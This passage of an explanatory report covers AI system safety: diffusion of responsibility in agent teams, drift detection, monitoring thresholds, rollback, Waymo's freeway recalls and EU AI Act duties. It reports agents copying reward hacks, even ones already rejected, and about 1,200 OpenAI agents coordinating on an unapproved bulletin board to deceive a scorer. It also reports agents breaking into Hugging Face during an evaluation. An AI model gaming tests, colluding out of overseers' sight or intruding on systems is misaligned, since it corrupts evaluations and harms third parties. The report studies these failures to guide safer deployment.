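The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is strong on the sepsis task but weaker elsewhere. On the news task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so they can be more confident that a safety lead improved the results than about why it did. On ten consulting jobs, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics rating of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. The researchers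 tested only Anthropic's models.

The remedies also have drawbacks. The two goals conflicted, so catching more sepsis meant spending more money, and a cautious program treats more healthy people. Srinivasan and colleagues judged a team by how closely it matched a single agent. That standard is reasonable for their question, but it doesn't establish how many patients should be treated.

An agent that stays strictly within its task may overlook a danger, but one that freely acts outside it may cause side effects, such as deleting another team's file. Giving only one agent broad authority reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For refunds, the retailer could go further by letting its safety lead see the whole claim and stop any payment, but not issue or increase one. If the lead stops a payment by mistake, an honest customer has to wait for staff, which is much easier to put right than a bad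 payment.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned it down.

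The effect persisted when Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had previously seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Faisal describes a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer.

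Suppose one of the retailer's agents discovers that marking a delivery as "lost" gets any claim approved. Blocking that claim won't stop the other agents from trying the same trick if they can still read about it in their shared notes. The retailer should remove the trick from the notes, fix the check it exploited, and restart with a clean history any agent that has seen it.

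## How is safety kept up after release?

A retailer tests its refund agent in March. By November, its furniture chain has brought in new customers, managers have rewritten the refund policy, the courier has changed its tracking codes, and the supplier has replaced the language model. The March results may no longer apply, so Pan and colleagues want a system's safety case to list the changes that should trigger new tests. The retailer can easily record its own changes, but it also needs a way to notice unannounced ones.

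### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Drift detection compares recent inputs with older ones. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks data, describes how developers first give the detector a reference sample and then feed it batches of new data. The retailer's reference sample should come from the period its tests covered. For each new batch, the detector returns a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. A common rule is to treat a p-value below 5% as drift.

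The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* is a standard choice for a single number, such as the price of an order. Suppose the retailer takes ten random claims from the test period and ten from this week, and sorts them by price:

- Test period: $12, $15, $18, $22, $25, $28, $30, $35, $40, $90
- This week: $20, $33, $45, $60, $75, $80, $95, $110, $150, $280

Let F(x) be the share of claims at or below price x. The test finds the price at which the two shares differ most:

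D = max over x of | F_new(x) − F_ref(x) |

Here that price is $40. Nine of the ten older claims are at or below it, but only two of the ten new ones are, so D is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If both samples came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.2% of the time. The retailer should conclude that prices have risen. Its safety claim covers only orders under $300, so it should also check whether any customer claims are now for orders outside that limit.

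Large samples can make the test too sensitive. With 10,000 claims in each sample, a gap of 0.02 brings the p-value below 5%, even though such a small change hardly matters. For this reason, one of DataEval's detectors caps the batch size in its calculation at 75 examples, so it ignores shifts in the average smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

Testing more features produces more false alarms. If the retailer tests 20 unrelated features at 5% each, at least one will raise a false alarm in 64% of batches (1 − 0.95²⁰). The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here, so that only about 5% of batches raise a false alarm. The stricter threshold also makes it harder to detect real drift in any one feature.

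The retailer can't tell from any of these results whether the agent is making more mistakes, since claims about expensive wardrobes may be easy to handle. DataEval also describes monitoring the model's confidence instead of its inputs. That method ignores changes that don't affect the model, but it misses cases where the model is confidently wrong. Neither method reliably detects concept shift, such as a longer return period, so someone has to check the answers to detect it.

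### False alarms, delays and missing outcomes

Suppose staff investigate 100 random refund decisions a day and normally find two errors. A new kind of fraud then raises the agent's error rate from 2% to 6%. The retailer has to choose how many errors in one day should raise an alarm.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms at the normal error rate | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | One every 20 days | 1.4 days |
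| 8 errors | One every 3 years | 4 days |

At 10,000 claims a day, the fraud causes 400 additional errors a day, so the stricter threshold lets through about 1,000 more errors before the alarm. But staff who investigate a false alarm every 20 days may stop taking alarms seriously. Checking more decisions each day would reduce both the errors before the alarm and the number of false alarms, but would take more staff time. Pan and colleagues recommend strengthening the response as the risk increases, from extra logging to a complete stop. The retailer could use both thresholds, having staff check another 200 decisions after five errors and stopping the agent from paying refunds after eight.

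The facts needed to judge a decision often arrive late. A bank may reverse a charge weeks after an AI agent paid a refund, and a borrower may default years after the lender approved the loan. Recent periods therefore look better than they were. Suppose 40% of a retailer's wrong refunds come to light within one month and 80% within three. The retailer knows of 12 wrong refunds from claims one month old and 24 from an equal number of claims three months old. Dividing each count by the share expected to have come to light gives an estimate of 30 wrong refunds in both groups (12/0.4 and 24/0.8), so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the delay. This correction assumes that errors still come to light at the usual speed, which may be false for a new kind of fraud.

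A company won't learn about some outcomes unless it looks for them. Few customers report refunds they weren't owed, so staff have to find these through random checks. Similarly, a lender has to approve some applicants at random to learn whether people it would normally reject would repay.

### Releasing, pinning and rolling back

In a *staged release*, the retailer sends a small random share of conversations to a new version and the rest to the old one. If the new version gets 10% of decisions wrong, a 1% release causes about 10 wrong decisions a day, compared with 1,000 for a full release. Because the split is random, both versions handle the same mix of customers, so a holiday rush doesn't skew the comparison. However, evidence builds up slowly. At 100 conversations a day, the retailer needs three days without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about ten months to rule out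 one above 1 in 10,000. Staged release works well for common faults, but the retailer still needs limits in the payment code for rare ones.

The supplier can also change the model. *Version pinning* means requesting a particular dated version instead of the newest one, which gives the retailer time to test a replacement before the supplier retires the old version. The retailer should run the same cases through both models and compare the results case by case. If the old model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 960, the new model may still fail 25 cases that the old one handled. Someone should read those 25, because a serious failure, such as revealing a customer's address, isn't offset by better answers about delivery dates.

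Pinning keeps the model the same, but the software that runs it can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse at times during August and early September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

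Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations. The company corrected the routing, rolled back the changes behind the other two faults, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A retailer can run similar tests from outside by sending its agent the same few hundred test claims every day, even when nobody has announced a change.

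*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It works only if the retailer has kept everything that version needs, including its instructions, tool definitions and database format. Before a release, the retailer should therefore practise rolling back and decide which measurements would trigger it. Even with preparation, rollback can take time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Rollback also can't recover money the new version has already paid out, and it doesn't help if the problem comes from a change in the customers rather than the software.

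### Why counts need exposure

Engineers call the routine for learning from failures a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS). Staff record each failure along with the version and tools in use, find the cause, make a repair, and check whether failures of that kind become rarer. Pan and colleagues count retraining, revising a policy and narrowing a permission as repairs.

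Checking whether a repair worked requires measuring *exposure*, which is how much people used the system. Suppose the refund agent has 12 incidents in 4,000 tasks before a repair and 20 incidents in 20,000 tasks afterwards. The rate has fallen from 3 to 1 per thousand tasks, even though the count has risen. If the true rate hadn't changed and the incidents were independent, the chance that at least 12 of the 32 incidents would fall in the first period is only about 0.4%, so the improvement is probably real.

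This conclusion could be wrong in two ways. If most of the additional tasks were simple questions about delivery dates, the rate would have fallen without any repair. If one faulty update caused eight of the first 12 incidents, the incidents weren't independent, and chance becomes a much better explanation. Public collections of AI incidents usually have no exposure figures. Pan and colleagues consider them useful for learning about causes but not for estimating failure rates.

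Driverless cars have better records, because California collects reports of both mileage and *disengagements*, occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, they fitted the formula

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. The table converts β into a monthly percentage change and adds a 95% range based on their corrected figures.

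| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Its rate also appeared to be falling by 2.1% a month, or about 40% over two years. The initial estimate of β was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, assuming that the variance of each monthly count equaled its expected value, as it would if disengagements occurred independently. The variance of Waymo's counts was actually about 2.03 times their expected value. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 raises it to 0.016, so β is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and chance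 could easily produce such a trend.

Pan and colleagues conclude that continuing to monitor Waymo was more honest than reporting progress. Waymo may well have improved, but two years of monthly totals aren't enough to show it. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the correction.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of safety, since they miss dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists this among the crashes that were enough to shut down whole driverless programmes. Cruise's disengagement rate had fallen, but that gave little indication of how a car would behave with a person underneath it.

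### Waymo's closed freeways

Waymo's operating envelope is a formal document that the industry calls an *operational design domain*. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain in November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento. The company opened its freeway service in stages, and Police1 reported that passengers around San Francisco and Phoenix could use it before those in Austin and Atlanta.

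Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times in 2026, six times in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In Johns (2026), *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, Elliot Slade describes signs, lights and cones on Highway 101. His car first tried to merge into another lane, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". Waymo restricted its freeway driving and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct their software.

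The problem came back after Waymo returned to the freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, saying that the entries had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs and were an imminent hazard. The order covered only California, despite the article's headline, but Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. It kept operating on city streets.

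Waymo then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed lanes 11 times and that Waymo had no final repair for that fault. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

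Comparing the 13 entries behind the June recall with the 11 behind the November one doesn't show whether the first repair helped unless we also know how many closures the cars encountered in each period. After the repair, the cars might have entered a smaller share of closures but made many more trips.

Waymo did not intend its cars to drive in closed lanes, so the fault was that they failed to recognise when they were outside the conditions they were designed for. The refund agent would have the same problem if it treated a subscription request as an ordinary refund. A car can use a map to determine whether it is on a freeway, but the map may not show a lane that a crew closed minutes ago. Excluding all freeways is crude, but Waymo can enforce that limit reliably while it works on recognising closures.

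### Safer on average

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

Waymo took its own crashes from the reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator, and counted them regardless of fault. It calculated the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The method follows peer-reviewed work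 by Waymo's researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (with a 95% range of 60% to 75%). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small.

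Teoh and colleagues also caution that deciding which crashes a person would report is subjective, and that almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The empty cars probably explain only part of Waymo's advantage, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) likewise called the human standard "way too low". Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish that its cars are safe enough. It makes that claim separately, in a safety case, before releasing a new version.

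Both comparisons exclude freeways, so the 82% figure is no evidence against California's order. Even a comparison that included them could hide the problem. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 10 per million miles beside roadworks. A driverless car causes 0.7 on ordinary roads but 1,000 beside roadworks, and one mile in 10,000 is beside roadworks. Its overall rate is

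0.9999 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.8

A self-driving car could have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and still be 100 times as dangerous as they are at roadworks. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may be far less dangerous. Passengers on ordinary streets would get most of the benefit, while road workers would bear most of the added risk. A company should therefore report results for rare, severe situations separately, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they kept safety violations out of their average.

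The DMV's restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. By the same rule as for clean test runs, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that they enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. Waymo could collect this evidence on a test track, in simulation or with a safety driver on board, provided the closures resemble those that road crews set up. Driving another 100 million miles on city streets would add very little to this evidence.

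## What do laws and standards require?

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate there. Companies can release most business AI without permission, but the law still either sets duties they must meet before release or makes them pay for harm afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets the most detailed duties that apply before an AI system is released. Its main safety requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that affects the safety of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

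### Three articles applied to a lender

The lender that retrains its model on its own loans would have a high-risk system, because the European Commission gives credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as an example of one. If the lender built the model itself, it is both the provider and the deployer.

Article 9 covers risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text, which requires providers to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It ranks the remedies in an order that engineers such as Leveson were already using:

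1. Remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that design can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The lender stopped lending to any occupation with a recorded default rate above 10%. Because it applied this rule after only 20 loans, it shut out 7.5% of sound occupations through bad luck. Waiting for 200 loans would be a design fix and would lower that figure to about 0.1%. But in an occupation where 15% of borrowers really do default, the lender would make 180 more loans and see about 27 more defaults before it could stop. Approving some applicants at random would be a control, and warning loan officers about occupations with few records would be information. A lender that offered only the warning, when it could have changed the rule, would not be following Article 9.

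The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance. If the lender had decided that at most 1% of sound occupations could close by chance, its original rule would have failed the test and the new one would have passed. But the lender chooses the 1% itself. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not set a level.

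The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and halt it in a safe state. The lender has to work out what a safe state is. Applicants would suffer if the stop button left the system refusing every application, so the button should send applications to loan officers instead.

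Providers must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers knew that their checks were only basic and still missed most of the defects that got past those checks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a provider can explain automation bias well to loan officers, but their employer may then give them too little time to check anything. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm each match, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. An inspector can easily check whether a second person confirmed a match.

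Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. A declared figure can also mislead a buyer even when it is correct. For instance, the sepsis model's AUC was much higher when researchers counted each patient once than when they counted every score.

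High-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but doesn't require them. For the lender, such a plan might send applications to staff whenever the credit agency's data stops arriving. Systems that keep learning after release must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. The lender's monthly retraining fits this description well, and approving some applications at random would be one way to comply.

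### Why the refund agent probably falls outside

The refund agent serves customers in the United States and Canada, so the AI Act doesn't apply to it. If the retailer started selling in France, the Act would apply, but the agent would probably still not be high-risk. Classification depends on the system's intended use, and shop refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission gives two similar examples that fall outside the high-risk categories for credit and insurance: a system that handles complaints about loan decisions, and one that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay.

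The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), so details could change. Having staff approve every refund would not affect the agent's classification. datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* explains that the draft requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not exempt a system because it has such oversight. The agent would probably become high-risk if the retailer let it assess which shoppers could afford to pay in instalments, because it would then be judging their creditworthiness.

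A list of uses is easy to apply, but it can miss severe hazards. Revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner could do far more harm than refusing a small loan, yet that possibility doesn't make the agent high-risk. Data protection law would still apply to the disclosure. In France, transparency rules would also require the retailer to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists those rules as in force since 2 August 2026.

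### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late supporting standards and to member states being slow to set up enforcement authorities.

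Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Because a single sale is enough to qualify, a supplier that sells one copy of a credit-scoring product in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. This rule avoids disrupting existing products, but it also gives suppliers a reason to release before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

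### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Words such as "appropriate" are imprecise, and *harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission checks it against the Act. If the Commission approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows the published standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the lender followed a harmonised standard on robustness, a regulator who thought the system was fragile would have to prove that the system broke the law. Otherwise, the lender would have to show by other means that its system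 was robust enough. Following a standard is voluntary, but this advantage gives companies a strong reason to do so.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June 2026; presumption of conformity since October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Originally accuracy and robustness, now apparently transparency | Draft |
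| EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5 | Accuracy; robustness | Projects opened in August 2026 |

EN 18286 was the first standard approved in support of the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It has legal effect from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, including how it assigns responsibilities and keeps records. A well-organised company can still build a fragile model, so the standard does little to define how robust a product must be.

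CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One lender could therefore accept that 1% of sound occupations close by chance and another could accept 5%, provided that each followed the process and could justify its choice.

The committee seems to have split prEN 18229-2, the draft standard on accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from Germany's standards body, still titles the draft "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the same draft as "Transparency". DIN opened a separate project for robustness on 4 August 2026, and another DIN page shows one for accuracy with the same start date. If the committee did split the draft, the robustness standard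 has about 16 months from that date until the lender's duties begin, including the time the Commission needs to review it.

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work. In October 2025 they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. The first version could therefore contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out and still give companies a presumption of conformity.

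Some companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality system the Act requires. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the EU's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, describes a similar problem with existing international standards, which mostly protect the aims of the organisation using AI. For example, a lender may lose very little money by wrongly refusing a few hundred good applicants, even though each of them may lose the chance to buy a home.

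### Functional safety and the NIST framework

Engineers who build safety equipment, such as a system that stops a machine when someone reaches into it, have their own standards. *Functional safety* is the part of a product's safety that depends on such equipment working correctly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, ordinary software that keeps AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI used to help design safety functions. The balanced-pole experiment used the second arrangement, with a simple monitor and controller taking over from a neural network.

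TR 5469 explains that existing methods don't transfer easily to AI because engineers normally check safety software against a specification, while a learned model's behaviour comes largely from its training data. If the model continues to learn after release, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Some functional safety standards forbid AI altogether.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and no company can be certified against it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. At least one part, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. These documents matter more for a robot in the retailer's warehouse than for its refund agent, but the agent's designers can borrow the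 idea of keeping the most important limits outside the model.

In the United States, the best-known general guide is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund agent, these might mean naming someone who can switch it off, listing the people it could harm, testing how often it makes each kind of mistake, and deciding which problems to fix first. The outcomes listed under "measure" include that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

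### Who pays after a mistake

A company can be liable for an AI system's mistakes even where no special AI law applies. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable under ordinary negligence law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after the trip.

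Air Canada refused the reduced fare and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a retailer whose agent promises a Canadian customer a refund that the retailer's policy rules out. Small awards can add up. If the agent handled 10,000 conversations a day and made a mistake costing about C$650 in one of every 1,000, the retailer would owe about C$6,500 a day if every affected customer claimed. The agent could avoid many such mistakes by quoting the current policy word for word instead of describing it from memory.

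The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who was wrongly refused a refund couldn't use it. If the agent revealed the address of a customer in France and her former partner then attacked her, she might have a claim against the agent's supplier, though a court would have to decide whether the agent was defective.

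The directive also gives safety records more legal weight. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Records can also count against the company that wrote them. If the retailer's hazard analysis lists the disclosure of addresses and nobody acts on it, the document shows that the company knew of the danger.

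A much larger incident led to a lawsuit in California. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to consider which safeguards would have been adequate, which is much the same question that the word "appropriate" leaves open in Article 15.

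### Checkable safety or more paperwork?

Supporters of the European approach say it makes safety verifiable, and they are partly right. A regulator can ask the lender for the threshold it set before testing, compare it with the results, and check the declared accuracy against recent loans. For some AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, the European Union has also given the Commission's AI Office the power to demand access to the system, inspect offices and question staff.

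Critics reply that the rules reward companies for producing documents. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no questions, including whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A provider whose system failed every test could truthfully answer yes. The checklist isn't the law, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable as well as documented. But the lender would normally judge that itself, because biometric systems are the only listed use for which the Act currently involves outside assessors.

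From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI models to have an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any US state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could give the retailer better evidence about the model its agent runs on, but they won't cover the retailer's own refund tool. Auditors are also most useful when they have a clear requirement to check.

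The most serious criticism of Article 15 and the draft risk standard is that neither gives a number for "appropriate" robustness. But a single number would not work for every system. An error rate of 1% might be fine for software that sorts complaints by topic but would be intolerable for software that lands aircraft. The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards may not be able to set accuracy thresholds or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It wants standards to make providers show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are suitable. Developers also have an incentive to train for fixed tests, as they have done with public benchmarks.

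The critics are therefore right about the gap, but rules about evidence would fill it better than one universal threshold. A robustness standard could require every provider to state the failure it is measuring, the test conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate, the reason for choosing that rate, and the number of independent tests. A regulator could then reject a claim of one failure in 10,000 that was based on 300 runs without a failure. Sector standards could add limits on failure rates where enough experience exists, as aviation regulators have done.

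The retailer can write the missing number into its contract with the agent's supplier without waiting for such a standard. For example, it could require 300,000 realistic test conversations without a leaked address before launch, and a new round of tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
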